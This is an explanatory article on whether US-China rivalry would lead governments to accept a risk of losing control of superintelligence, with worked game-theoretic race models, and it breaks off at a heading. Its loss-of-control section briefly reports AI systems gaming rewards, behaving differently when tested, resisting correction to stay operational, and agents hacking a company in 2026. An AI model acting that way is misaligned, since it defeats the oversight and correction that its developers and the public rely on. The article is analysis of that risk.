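# The US-China race to superintelligence and the risk of losing control of it

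## What the claim says and the terms it uses

A common claim in writing on artificial intelligence (AI) policy is that the US and Chinese governments will accept a risk of losing control of AI that they would otherwise refuse, because each will fear its rival more than it fears the technology. Both countries are at the forefront of AI, and each has reason to worry that the other will build a system far more capable than any human and use it to gain a dominance that nobody can later undo. That worry gives a government a reason to hurry. Each also has reason to worry that such a system, whoever builds it, will escape everyone's control, which is a reason to slow down.

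### Superintelligence, and what Washington calls by that name

Artificial superintelligence (ASI), or simply superintelligence, is an AI system that greatly exceeds human performance in almost every cognitive task. Writers usually treat artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that does most cognitive tasks at least as well as capable humans, as an earlier milestone. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) suggests that a superintelligence might be as far above people as people are above frogs or fieldmice. The paper calls superintelligence only a theoretical possibility for now, but notes that a few researchers think AGI has already arrived.

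The step from AGI to superintelligence could be short. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), a paper by AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, former Google head Eric Schmidt and Scale AI founder Alexandr Wang, describes an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems take over AI research entirely and design their own successors. In the paper's example, a developer makes 10,000 copies of a system that does world-class research at 100 times human speed. Even if all that labour sped up progress only tenfold, a decade of AI development would fit into a year.

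"Superintelligence" has had a second meaning in Washington since September 2026. Executive Order 14434, which President Trump signed on 29 September, tells federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" and "SI" instead of "Artificial Intelligence" and "AI". The aim is to improve the public's opinion of the technology, according to the Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order 'inaugurating era of Super Intelligence'*, which prints the full text. The order gives the new term the same scope as the existing legal definition of artificial intelligence. Business Today's *'AI is like fake news'* explains that this definition covers machine-based systems that make predictions, recommendations or decisions in pursuit of objectives that people have set. The definition is broad and would seem to include a service that recommends films.

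An official statement about "SI" may have nothing to do with superintelligence. In early November Trump wrote that he was "100 percent in favor of Super Intelligence (SI)" and would work with states that wanted to become rich "by having them". RadarOnline's *Donald Trump Declares He's '100 Percent in Favor of Super Intelligence'* (2026) places the post amid complaints about the electricity and water that large data centres use, and "them" apparently means the data centres. The post should not be read as an endorsement of machines beyond human ability. On 4 October Trump announced the "Super Intelligence Force", a federal task force under the Director of National Intelligence, Jay Clayton (Carter, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*, 2026). Its name alone does not show that the government has a programme to build superintelligence.

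The meaning may change again. The order gave the president's science adviser 60 days to propose a new legal definition that reflects the "capabilities" of frontier systems. Only Congress can enact one, as the law firm Arnold & Porter points out in *What's In A Name?* (2026). Officials can also use "SI" to mean very advanced systems, so readers have to judge the meaning from context.

### Decisive advantage and the security dilemma

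The fear of a rival's dominance rests on the idea of a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough for one state to impose its will on all others, including nuclear-armed ones. Hendrycks and colleagues call nearly the same thing a "strategic monopoly". They distinguish it from "subnuclear dominance", in which a state can subdue its adversaries in most respects but their nuclear deterrents still work. A cyberweapon that wrecked a country's infrastructure might be enough for subnuclear dominance, but a strategic monopoly would require something like locating every hidden submarine and mobile launcher, or building an impenetrable missile defence.

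Writers disagree about whether superintelligence could deliver that. The political scientist James Fearon, whom Rendall and colleagues cite, thinks countermeasures could thwart such attempts even by a superintelligence. Others expect espionage to make any lead short-lived. Even a brilliant design would also have to go through procurement and production before it changed the balance of power.

A state can join a race for dominance without wanting dominance. In a security dilemma, steps that one state takes to protect itself make its rival less safe, so the rival responds in kind. For example, a family might buy a heavy car because it protects them better in a collision. Their neighbours, who drive a small car, are now worse off in a crash with it, so they buy a heavy one too. Both households have spent a lot of money and are about as safe as they were before. Similarly, a project that Washington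 regards as insurance against China can look to Beijing like a bid for supremacy, and a Chinese project can look the same to Washington. Rendall and colleagues argue that the mere possibility of world dominance for whoever reaches superintelligence first could set off an intense security dilemma.

### Why control might be lost

Loss of control means that AI systems act against the intentions of their developers and of governments, and nobody can correct or stop them any longer. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) names two conditions for the scenarios that experts usually discuss. Some systems would need the ability to undermine human control, and they would have to use it, either because someone designed them to or because technical faults produced behaviour that nobody intended. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) also counts cases in which people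 passively cede control. Rivalry can contribute to those cases too. Hendrycks and colleagues describe one path in which armed forces hand over decision after decision to automated systems because a force without them would be outmatched.

The main technical worry is that developers have no reliable way to give a system the goals they intend, or to check which goals it has acquired. In reinforcement learning, a central training method, a system receives rewards that stand in for what people want, and capable systems often find unintended ways to collect them. Even when a system behaves correctly, the reward is weak evidence of why, because many different goals can produce the same behaviour in training but different behaviour once the system is in use. Testing is also of limited help, because current frontier systems can frequently tell when they are being tested and sometimes act differently,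 as Rendall and colleagues report. They also cite investigations of a 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents hacked the AI company Hugging Face as evidence that systems already knowingly break rules in pursuit of reward.

A superintelligence with the wrong goal would have a reason to resist correction, because staying in operation and gaining resources help with almost any goal. It could harm people without malice, as in Stephen Hawking's comparison to an engineer whose hydroelectric project floods an anthill.

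Experts disagree widely about how likely loss of control is. The *International AI Safety Report* found that some consider it implausible, some consider it likely, and others consider the likelihood modest but the harm severe enough to warrant attention. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers cited by Rendall and colleagues, 40 per cent saw at least an even chance of power-seeking AI emerging by 2043, a weaker claim than a forecast that humans will lose control. Rose Hadshar reviewed the evidence that same year and found it hard to be extremely confident either that the danger is large or that it is absent. Both international documents of 2025 said that the systems of the time lacked the necessary abilities, but both predate the models of 2026.

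### The double-digit risk

*Superintelligence Strategy* links the fear of losing the race to the fear of losing control of AI in a passage that later writers quote at length. It cites the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red", which treated defeat by the adversary as worse than the risk of nuclear war. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that officials in an AI race could reason similarly and "tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control" if falling behind a rival seemed unacceptable.

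A double-digit risk means at least one chance in ten. The paper compares this with the limit of three in a million that Arthur Compton, a leading physicist of the Manhattan Project, put on the chance that the first atomic device would ignite the atmosphere. One in ten is more than thirty thousand times as high. The risk also grows with the number of states that take it, which is why the paper uses the phrase "global Russian roulette". If two states each ran an independent 10 per cent risk of losing control, the chance that at least one of them did so would be 19 per cent. According to the paper, one such event is enough to endanger everybody.

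The passage warns about what "could" or "might" happen. It names no official who has accepted such odds, and it supports its claim about psychology with an analogy to the Cold War. The paper uses the warning partly to motivate a form of deterrence in which states threaten to sabotage each other's most dangerous projects. Hendrycks had made a similar point two years earlier in *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023), which has a section headed "Actors May Risk Extinction Over Individual Defeat".

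### Four links and the evidence for each

The claim is easier to test in pieces. It says that:

1. leaders believe that arriving first at superintelligence is decisive;
2. they believe that the rival is close and trying to get there;
3. they therefore give up caution;
4. giving up caution makes loss of control more likely.

If any one of these is false, the argument breaks, even if the other three are true.

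What leaders believe about the prize and the rival is a separate question from whether they are right. Official statements are the most obvious evidence of their beliefs, but officials and companies that want money or lighter regulation have a reason to exaggerate a foreign threat. Rendall and colleagues doubt that China is racing to superintelligence, and they quote Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh's conclusion that the story of a Chinese race is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". Budgets and internal papers, where available, would be better evidence than speeches. Measurements of the two countries' models and chips show whether a belief about the rival is correct, and better information might slow a race that began with a mistake. Strategic argument can similarly test the belief that whoever reaches superintelligence first wins everything.

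It is harder to establish that such beliefs make leaders give up caution. Formal models show under which assumptions a rational government would do so, but not whether Washington or Beijing fits those assumptions. Earlier weapons races involved real leaders who felt real fear, but the technology was different. Simulation games and surveys let researchers vary the situation, though the participants' decisions don't put a real country at risk. The conduct of companies and governments is the most direct evidence, but it has many causes. A company that shortens its safety tests may be responding to a competitor in San Francisco rather than one in Beijing. The record of talks between the two governments, including the summits of 2026, is relevant to whether leaders take a way out of the race when they have one.

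Rendall and colleagues expect many policymakers to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction. A leader who thinks that way would not be knowingly gambling against bad odds, and might skip the precautions with or without a rival. The risk would then be real, but the rivalry would not have caused it. To show that rivalry was the cause, one needs evidence that a government took few precautions and some sign that it would have taken more had the rival been absent or further behind.

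How less caution leads to loss of control is a technical question. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) says that the less cautious a developer is, for instance because of perceived competitive pressure, the greater the risk of an accident. According to Rendall and colleagues, a race leaves less time and money for safety work, encourages secrecy, and makes joint safety research with the rival much harder.

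How much caution reduces the risk depends on how hard superintelligence is to control. If moderate care is enough, a hurried developer may still keep control. If no known method works, taking care while building the system helps very little. Hendrycks and colleagues lean toward the pessimistic view. They consider loss of control highly likely in a full-speed recursion, even with the best existing safeguards. On that view, the precaution that matters is not starting the recursion.

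Experiments so far provide only limited evidence on this question. *A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control* (2026) scored AI models on several risk factors, multiplied the scores together, and compared the result with the models' behaviour in long simulated scenarios in contained environments. Higher combined scores were associated with more failures, with a correlation of 0.57. GPT-5.2 failed less often than Gemini 3 Pro, although their capabilities were similar. Something other than capability therefore affects how often models fail, and developers' choices may be part of it. But the comparison does not show that haste caused the difference between the two models, and contained tests of today's systems cannot reproduce a system that outwits its testers.

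### Whether states should take the risk

The claim is about causes. Whether a state should accept the risk is a separate question, and people who agree about the danger answer it differently. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in 2024 that the United States should compete fiercely, partly because AI might be hard to control. He reasoned that a country with a comfortable lead could use some of that lead to work on safety. Rendall and colleagues see the same danger but conclude that the United States should put safety first and avoid provoking a race.

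People disagree partly about probabilities, which evidence can help settle, and partly about how bad the outcomes are. Suppose an official believes that racing raises the chance of losing control by 10 percentage points and lowers the chance of defeat by the rival by 30. If the official weighs each outcome by its probability, racing is worth it only if loss of control is less than three times as bad as defeat. An official who would rather be dead than live under communist rule would race, while one who thinks human extinction is incomparably worse than living under a victorious rival would refuse, even at much better odds.

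## Race models in which caution costs speed

Much of the formal work on AI races starts from a short model in *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), in which several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team would take every precaution if it had no rivals, so any caution it gives up is due to competition. The model therefore isolates the third link in the claim, that fear of a rival makes leaders less careful, but it applies only to leaders who resemble these teams.

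### A race that the smallest lead decides

Each team has a capability *c*, which represents its talent, money and other resources. It chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow it down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first. The winner's AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s* and otherwise works as intended, so the risk depends only on the winner's safety level.

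A team values its own safe win at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's safe win at 1 − *e*, where *e* is the "enmity" between the teams. A team doesn't care who wins safely if *e* = 0, and considers a rival's safe win as bad as a disaster if *e* = 1. Enmity is therefore the winner's advantage (how much better a team's own safe win is than a rival's) as a fraction of the loss from a disaster.

Now take two teams that know each other's capability, and call the gap between them Δ. Suppose the leader chooses safety *s*. To overtake, the follower has to make up the gap by being less careful, which means a safety level just below *s* − Δ. Winning that way is worth about *s* − Δ to it. Staying behind is worth (1 − *e*)*s*, the value of the leader's safe win multiplied by the chance that the win is safe. The follower therefore stays behind as long as

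(1 − *e*)*s* ≥ *s* − Δ, which simplifies to *s* ≤ Δ/*e*.

Armstrong and colleagues find that the leader chooses *s* = Δ/*e*, or 1 if Δ/*e* is larger than 1, because it wants to be as safe as it can without losing.

With a gap of 0.3 and *e* = 1, the leader's safety is 0.3 and the risk of disaster is 70 per cent. The follower has dropped all precautions, and the leader can take only as many as its lead allows without being overtaken. With the same gap and *e* = 0.5, the leader's safety is 0.6 and the risk is 40 per cent. The follower could still overtake by cutting its safety to just under 0.3, but this would gain it nothing, because staying behind is worth half of 0.6, or 0.3. If the leader took full precautions, the follower could win with a safety level just under 0.7. That is worth more than the 0.5 it would get by losing, so it would try to win.

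If both teams had taken full precautions, the leader would still have won and both teams would have been better off. In the second example, the payoffs would have been 1 and 0.5 instead of 0.6 and 0.3.

Close races are the most dangerous. As the gap between the teams shrinks towards zero, so does the leader's safety, and in a dead heat disaster is certain for any enmity above zero. Even at an enmity of *e* = 0.1, a gap of 0.01 leaves a 90 per cent risk. Teams that barely mind losing to each other still take this risk because the highest score always wins, however small the margin. When the two are nearly level, the one behind can win by being slightly less careful, which gives the other the same reason to cut its own safety.

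Adding teams usually raises the risk, because the top two are then likely to be closer together. Armstrong and colleagues draw each team's capability at random from a range between 0 and µ, where a high µ means that capability matters much more than corner-cutting. At *e* = 1 and µ = 1, with all capabilities known, their formula gives an average risk of 67 per cent for two teams, 75 per cent for three and 83 per cent for five. A contest between the United States and China has two teams only if each government controls its own companies; otherwise, the figures for three or more teams are the relevant ones.

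Less hostility always reduces the risk in this model, and Armstrong and colleagues suggest building trust, sharing discoveries or merging projects. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) adds the option of sharing the prize. If the winner had to give half of it to causes that every team valued as highly as its own victory, an enmity of 1 would have the same effect as an enmity of 0.5, and the 70 per cent risk above would fall to 40 per cent. The proposal is for companies and depends on the winner keeping its promise, which no court could enforce against a state with a decisive strategic advantage.

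### When it helps to know where the rival is

One would expect better information to calm a race. Armstrong and colleagues found that it can do the opposite. They compared teams that know everyone's capability with teams that know only their own, and with teams that don't know even that. The last case sounds odd, but a team can know its budget and staff very well without knowing how hard AI is to build. For two teams, their formulas give these average risks of disaster:

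| What each team knows | *e* = 1, µ = 2 | *e* = 0.5, µ = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| No capabilities | 0% | 0% |
| Its own capability only | 33% | 56% |
| Both capabilities | 42% | 42% |

Risk is lowest in both columns when teams know neither their own capability nor their rival's, because they can't tell whether cutting corners on safety would win them the race or only endanger a victory they would have had anyway. A team that knows only its own capability cuts corners when it is weak, so the winner is dangerous only if both teams are weak. When both capabilities are known, the danger comes from the teams being closely matched. In the first column, capabilities vary widely, so two weak teams are less likely than two closely matched ones, and openness about capabilities raises the risk. In the second column, capabilities vary less and the teams are less hostile, and openness lowers the risk.

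These results still assume that the state with the higher score always wins. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2024) adds luck. A state whose score is ahead by *d* wins with probability 1/(1 + exp(−*md*)), where *m* is the "decisiveness" of the race. With a lead of 0.3, that state's chance of winning is 57 per cent at *m* = 1 and 95 per cent at *m* = 10. As *m* grows without limit, the results approach those of Armstrong and colleagues.

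A state has less reason to cut safety when luck plays a larger part in deciding the winner. In a dead heat, a state that lowers its safety by 0.1 raises its chance of winning from 50 to about 52.5 per cent at *m* = 1, where luck matters more, and to 73 per cent at *m* = 10. The extra risk of disaster is the same in both cases. The result that a dead heat leads to certain disaster therefore comes from assuming that luck plays no part in research, which is hard to believe of a technology that nobody has built.

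Whether openness helps also depends on how decisive the race is. In Emery-Xu and colleagues' main numerical example, with enmity at 0.9, public knowledge of capabilities is more dangerous than private knowledge when decisiveness (*m*) is above 6, and less dangerous when it is below. When luck plays a large part, a weak state that can see how far behind it is has little reason to gamble, and near-equals gain little by undercutting each other on safety. In a more decisive race, the incentive for near-equals to undercut each other becomes the stronger effect.

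Emery-Xu and colleagues infer that openness is useful early on, while progress is uncertain, and dangerous in the final sprint. They also warn that hype about rapid and certain progress can by itself raise the risk, since a state that believes a race is decisive will act as if it is. The intelligence recursion that Hendrycks and colleagues describe would presumably make the race for superintelligence very decisive near the end, because a small head start could grow into a large one. If so, knowing how far the other side has got may do the most harm just when each government most wants to know it.

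A state's caution also depends on how much it thinks its rival fears a disaster. In the model by Emery-Xu and colleagues, states differ in how much they mind a disaster, and a state that faces a less worried rival becomes less careful itself. They suggest that autocracies may worry less, because democracies tend to take more care to avoid casualties in war. This is a guess about regimes in general and is weak evidence of how Beijing views AI. But an American official who believed it would have a reason to cut corners even if it were false.

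### When a safer technology makes the race more dangerous

In both of these models, each side chooses once. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a working paper by Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022), models two states that repeatedly decide whether to deploy a technology now or wait until they understand it better. A state's knowledge rises through three levels, with a fixed chance of moving up in each period. The state can deploy the most powerful version its knowledge allows, or a weaker one that it understands better and that is less likely to cause a disaster. At the third level, the technology is completely safe. A disaster reduces each state's utility by 1, and losing the race reduces the loser's utility by *e*, which is less than 1.

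The model can be used to calculate how much risk of disaster a state would accept to beat its rival. Suppose the two states are level and both wait. Each has an even chance of winning later, so each expects to lose *e*/2. Now suppose one of them can make an attempt that ends the race with probability *p*, including a probability *d* of ending it in disaster. The attempt is better than waiting if *pe*/2 is greater than *d*. If *p* is one half, a state with enmity *e* of 0.3 accepts a risk of up to 7.5 per cent per attempt, and a state with enmity of 0.8 accepts up to 20 per cent. The second figure is a double-digit risk of the kind that Hendrycks and colleagues warn about, and in this model a state can accept it after calm calculation. These values of *p* and *e* are only illustrations, and nobody knows the real ones.

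A technical improvement in safety can backfire in this setting. Stafford and colleagues give an example in which enmity is 0.3 and one state is ahead. If the most powerful version carries a risk of disaster above about 20 per cent each time a state uses it, both states can hold back, deploying only the weaker version even if the follower catches up. If the risk is below about 17 per cent, both deploy the most powerful version at every stage. Research that cut the risk from just above 20 per cent to just below 17 would therefore raise the chance that the race ends in disaster.

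Further improvement below that threshold reduces the total risk, because the states are already using the dangerous version and can't respond by becoming bolder. Safety research is therefore more likely to help between bitter enemies, who are racing at full speed anyway, than between moderate rivals. Stafford and colleagues suggest that researchers might sometimes hold back a small advance until it has become a large one, or work on making a less powerful version safer so that states prefer it. They don't conclude that safety research is harmful. There is some reason to doubt the thresholds, because the analysis assumes that the states always settle on the least dangerous pattern of behaviour open to them, and real rivals might do worse.

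Stafford and colleagues also disagree with the earlier model about close races. A follower that is some way behind, but still has a decent chance with the technology it has, may gamble on a version it doesn't understand. If it caught up, it could get the same performance more safely. A tie is therefore less dangerous than a gap when enmity is high and the follower is capable. When enmity is moderate or the follower is weak, a follower that is behind waits instead of gambling, and catching up makes the race more dangerous.

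Holding a rival back, for instance by restricting its access to advanced chips, therefore lowers the risk if the rival falls so far behind that it gives up, but may raise it if the rival stays close enough to gamble. *The IAEA Solution*, a related model, examines a bargain in which the follower gives up one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. Under some conditions, both sides have reason to keep the bargain even if nobody enforces it.

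### How much depends on the assumptions

The models assume a single winner. If the loser can carry on and build its own superintelligence later, or if spies soon copy the winner's, then coming second is less bad and enmity is lower than it looks. But a second developer can also cause accidents. When Emery-Xu and colleagues let the loser's tests contribute to the risk, total risk went up. Each state is then more exposed to its rival's carelessness and benefits less from its own care. Dropping the assumption of a single winner can therefore raise or lower the modelled risk.

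The assumption that each team decides only once matters more. In the earlier example of two teams with enmity of 0.1 and a gap of 0.01, the leader takes a 90 per cent risk and expects a payoff of 0.1. If it dropped out for good and the other team saw this, the other team could take full precautions, and the former leader would get 0.9. This can't happen in the model of Armstrong and colleagues, because no team can respond to what a rival does.

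*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two companies that advance a technology at the same speed until each decides to stop for good. The risk of a disaster that ruins both rises or stays the same as the technology advances. If each company sees immediately when the other stops, neither goes past the point where advancing further would not be worth the risk even if its rival stood still, because a company that stops there knows the other will see it and stop too. If it takes long enough for each to learn that the other has stopped, stopping no longer brings a prompt response, and each may keep racing until disaster strikes because the other does.

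Fudenberg and Koh then add doubt about whether the rival would ever stop. If the companies trust each other little, they always race to disaster. With moderate trust, they may stop at once or never, and faster detection can at first make things worse because it tempts each to wait until the other has stopped. The model is about companies, but Fudenberg and Koh say it may also apply to the United States and China. It changes how to read the results on information, because knowing how capable a rival is can start a sprint, while seeing that a rival has stopped can end one. A government could in principle let inspectors confirm that it has stopped without revealing much about its capabilities. *To regulate or not* (2019) also spreads the race over many rounds, but its careless developer bears the risk alone, so it is less useful for understanding a disaster that everybody shares.

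All the race models that follow Armstrong and colleagues also assume that safety reduces speed or performance. Some precautions probably don't. An AI system that ignores its instructions is a poor product and a worse weapon, so developers have reasons of their own to fix part of the problem. Stafford and colleagues concede that the most effective design can also be the safer one in some respects. If the first half of the safety scale didn't slow developers at all, then with a gap of 0.3 and *e* = 1, the leader could reach a safety level of 0.8 without falling behind, and the risk would be 20 per cent instead of 70. Finding out how much speed developers really give up requires evidence about their conduct. The models also assume that a team can be completely safe if it gives up enough speed or performance. If that assumption is wrong, a team can be completely safe only by leaving the race.

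In the model of Armstrong and colleagues, two rivals who think catastrophe ten times worse than defeat can still race to a 90 per cent risk, because each can always be slightly less careful than the other. The model puts disaster at 0 and victory at 1 only for convenience, and enmity, *e*, sets where defeat lies between them. At *e* = 0.1, a disaster is ten times as great a loss as defeat. The model leaves out only people with enmity above 1, who would rather see a disaster than a rival's victory, as in "Better dead than Red". Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, say that their own model differs by letting the harm from losing control exceed the benefit of winning, but the older model already lets disaster be far worse than defeat. Their model also removes the option of being slightly less careful than a rival. A state can only pause or race, and a state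 that races accepts a substantial extra risk all at once.

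## Race models in which catastrophe can be worse than defeat

If the US and China can each only pause or race, they may be in one of two standard games. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by racing, whatever the other does, though both would rather that both paused than that both raced. In a trust game, also called a stag hunt, each side prefers to pause if the other pauses, and races only if it fears the other will.

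### Two games from the same race

*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, derives both games from one set-up. If both states pause, nobody builds superintelligence and nothing changes. If only one races, only that state builds it, and if both race, each has an even chance of being first. The first state to build it loses control of it with a fixed probability. Later systems don't matter, because the first one can block them.

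Suppose that winning safely is worth 10 to a state, a rival's safe win is worth −10, and the risk of losing control is 20 per cent. A state that considers loss of control exactly as bad as the rival's victory also puts it at −10. The expected payoffs then form a prisoner's dilemma (the US payoff comes first in each cell):

| | China pauses | China races |
|---|---|---|
| US pauses | 0, 0 | −10, 6 |
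| US races | 6, −10 | −2, −2 |

If China pauses, the United States gets 6 by racing and 0 by pausing. If China races, the United States gets −2 by racing and −10 by pausing. The United States therefore races in either case, and so does China, so both get −2, although both would get 0 if both paused.

Now suppose both states think losing control is nine times as bad as the rival's victory, and put it at −90. With everything else unchanged, they are in a trust game:

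| | China pauses | China races |
|---|---|---|
| US pauses | 0, 0 | −26, −10 |
| US races | −10, −26 | −18, −18 |

If China pauses, the United States now does better to pause too, because a 20 per cent chance of catastrophe outweighs a probable victory. If each side expects the other to pause, both will. But if the United States expects China to race, it will still race, because its payoff is −18 if it races and −26 if it pauses. The risk of losing control lowers its payoff by 18 either way, and racing at least gives it an even chance of winning.

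The worse losing control would be, the smaller the risk of it needed to turn the prisoner's dilemma into a trust game. In this set-up, the risk must exceed 50 per cent if losing control is as bad as winning is good, 10 per cent if it is nine times as bad, and 1 per cent if it is 99 times as bad. The post is partly a reply to Hunter Ash, an opponent of a pause, who wrote that deterrence fails unless the risk is "well north of 50%". That is true only for people who think losing control would be no worse than winning would be good.

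The worse defeat would be, the more trust the states need, although the kind of game they are playing here stays the same because a rival that has paused can't defeat anyone. In the trust game above, the United States gains 10 by matching a Chinese pause and loses 8 by pausing alone, so it should pause if it thinks China is at least 44 per cent likely to do the same. If defeat were worth −50 instead of −10, that threshold would rise to 71 per cent. Fear of the rival can therefore start a race between two governments that would both rather pause. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) also call the race to superintelligence a trust dilemma.

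### A model with four outcomes

Roussel and colleagues put the same choice into a fuller model, which also covers races in which one state is ahead. As in the model of Armstrong and colleagues, a safe win is worth 1 to the winner. A rival's safe win is worth 1 − *W*, where *W* is the winner's advantage and replaces enmity in the earlier model. Loss of control is worth −*C* to both states, instead of 0. If *W* = 1, defeat is worth 0, so loss of control is as bad as defeat when *C* = 0. When *C* = 1, loss of control is as far below defeat as defeat is below victory.

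If both states make the same choice, a leader with a capability gap of Δ has a 1/(1 + exp(−Δ/σ)) chance of winning, where σ is technological uncertainty. Emery-Xu and colleagues use the same formula but with decisiveness, which is low when σ is high. With a gap of 0.2 and σ = 0.2, the leader's chance is 73 per cent. Roussel and colleagues describe σ as uncertainty about whether anyone can build superintelligence at all, but in the formula one of the two states always succeeds, and a larger σ only makes the winner more random.

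A state that pauses has a safety level of 1, so it keeps control if it wins. A state that races has a safety level *s* of 0.85, which means a 15 per cent chance of losing control if it wins. Racing also makes it faster, so against a paused rival it competes as if it were 0.15 further ahead. If the two states are otherwise evenly matched and σ = 0.2, this raises the racing state's chance of winning from 50 to 68 per cent.

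Whether a state pauses depends on what its rival does. Let *L* be its chance of losing when both make the same choice, and let *B* = (1 − *s*)/σ. If its rival pauses, it also pauses when

*C* ≥ [*W*/(1 − *s*)] × (1 − exp(−*B*)) × *L* − 1.

If its rival races, it still pauses when

*C* ≥ [*sW*/(1 − *s*)] × (exp(*B*) − 1) × *L* − 1.

The leader and the follower have different values of *L*, so there are four thresholds in all. Depending on where *C* lies relative to them, Roussel and colleagues distinguish four "worlds":

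- Safe Harmony, in which both states pause and neither has to trust the other;
- Trust, in which each pauses if it expects the other to pause, and otherwise races;
- Subversion, in which the leader pauses and the follower races to overtake it;
- Preemption, in which both race.

With *W* = 1 and σ = 0.2, the thresholds are:

| | Level states | Leader, gap of 0.2 | Follower, gap of 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
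| Pauses if its rival pauses | *C* above 0.76 | Always | *C* above 1.57 |
| Pauses even if its rival races | *C* above 2.16 | *C* above 0.70 | *C* above 3.63 |

Two evenly matched states both race if *C* is below 0.76, face a trust game if it is between 0.76 and 2.16, and both pause if it is higher. When *C* is 1, a state that races against a paused rival wins 68 per cent of the time, but the risk of catastrophe reduces its expected payoff to 0.475, slightly less than the 0.5 it would get by pausing too. If the rival races, the state gets 0.275 by racing and only 0.22 by pausing. Both states can therefore settle on pausing, but only if each expects the other to pause.

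If one state has a lead of 0.2 and *C* is still 1, the leader pauses whatever the follower does. It would win 56 per cent of the time even against a racing follower, and racing too would add more danger than the better chance of winning would justify. With the leader pausing, the follower has a 27 per cent chance of winning if it also pauses and a 44 per cent chance if it races, so it races. The mutual pause that was possible between level states is therefore no longer possible. Control is lost if the follower wins and its AI then fails. This puts the probability of losing control at about 7 per cent, compared with 15 per cent if both states raced.

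A lead can also remove the follower's reason to race. If *C* is between 1.57 and 2.16, two evenly matched states may still race out of mistrust, but with a gap of Δ = 0.2, the leader pauses whatever the follower does, and the follower's best reply is to pause too. The same American lead could therefore tempt China to race or remove its reason to, depending on how bad both governments think losing control would be. Nobody knows how to convert a real lead in chips or models into a value of Δ, so 0.2 is only an illustration.

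A smaller prize makes a pause easier. If *W* falls from 1 to 0.7, the thresholds for level states fall from 0.76 and 2.16 to 0.23 and 1.22. A more predictable race makes a pause harder, as Emery-Xu and colleagues also found. If σ is 0.1 instead of 0.2, the thresholds rise to 1.59 and 8.86.

### What the pause model leaves out

The paper presents its result as a case for a moratorium on superintelligence, but in its model, if both states pause, one of them still builds superintelligence, with no risk. The model therefore compares careful development with hasty development, and it assumes that careful development is safe. It doesn't cover a ban under which neither state builds superintelligence, or a world in which no known precaution is enough.

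Safe Harmony also depends on this kind of pause. A state can rationally pause while its rival races because the paused state may still win, and its win would be safe. If a paused state had no chance of winning, it would prefer to race if its rival raced, however large *C* was. The mutual pause would then always depend on trust.

Roussel and colleagues infer the 15 per cent risk from surveys. In data from more than 2,700 researchers, between 38 and 51 per cent saw at least a 10 per cent chance of outcomes in this class. An older survey put the chance of bad or extremely bad outcomes at 31 per cent, while median forecasts of human extinction are often around 5 per cent. These figures estimate the overall danger of AI, but the model requires the extra danger from racing instead of pausing. The double-digit risk is therefore an assumption, whereas in the model of Armstrong and colleagues the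 risk results from the competition itself.

The same 15 per cent determines how much speed a state gains by racing. If the figure were 30 per cent, the thresholds for level states would be 0.29 and 3.06. Each state would be more willing to match a pause, because racing would be more dangerous, but less willing to pause alone, because its rival would gain more speed. Real shortcuts may not add danger and speed in such a fixed proportion.

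Each state also chooses only once, so unlike the companies in Fudenberg and Koh's model, it can't stop in response to the other stopping. Roussel and colleagues expect that in a longer game, a state would keep pausing until further safety work was worth less than getting ahead of its rival.

The assumption that both states share one estimate of *C* may matter most for the United States and China. Suppose they are level, and Washington puts *C* at 1 while Beijing puts it at 0.5. Beijing races whatever Washington does. Washington would pause if Beijing did, but because Beijing races, Washington races too. If Washington's estimate were 3, it would pause alone. In neither case do both pause, because Beijing's estimate is too low.

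If both governments instead think human extinction would be many times worse than living under a victorious rival, they are far above every threshold in the example. Both would then pause if they also believed in the 15 per cent risk. So if the model is roughly right and two evenly matched states are racing, either at least one government takes the danger less seriously than this, or the race is more predictable than in the example. The model gives little support to the idea that leaders would race while fully believing that catastrophe was likely.

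### Whether leaders are becoming more worried

Roussel and colleagues argue that the perceived cost of losing control is rising, which would make a mutual pause more likely. They point to the March 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause, which gathered more than 30,000 signatures, and to a statement two months later in which AI scientists and company heads compared the risk of extinction from AI to pandemics and nuclear war. They also cite President Biden's executive order on AI safety, the Bletchley Declaration that 28 countries signed in November 2023, and the AI safety institutes that followed. In a 2023 Reuters/Ipsos poll, 61 per cent of Americans saw AI as a threat to humanity.

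This is good evidence that concern became much more visible in 2023 and 2024. It is weaker evidence that the trend continued, because almost all of it comes from those two years and none of the polls repeats a question over time. President Trump also reversed part of the political response when he revoked Biden's order in January 2025. The model requires both sides to be worried, but only the Bletchley Declaration directly involves the Chinese government.

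The LessWrong post cites newer American polls, which its author had an AI agent find. In one from February 2026, 63 per cent of respondents thought AI was advancing too quickly and 2 per cent too slowly. In another from October 2025, 53 per cent thought it at least somewhat likely that AI would destroy humanity someday. These polls suggest that the public is still worried, but their questions differ from those in the 2023 polls.

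Most of this evidence is also about how likely a catastrophe is, while *C* measures how bad it would be. In the model, a belief that racing has become more dangerous would lower *s*, which Roussel and colleagues hold fixed. Petitions and polls show at most that leaders face some pressure to be careful, not what a head of government would accept to avoid defeat.

### RAND's prisoner's dilemma

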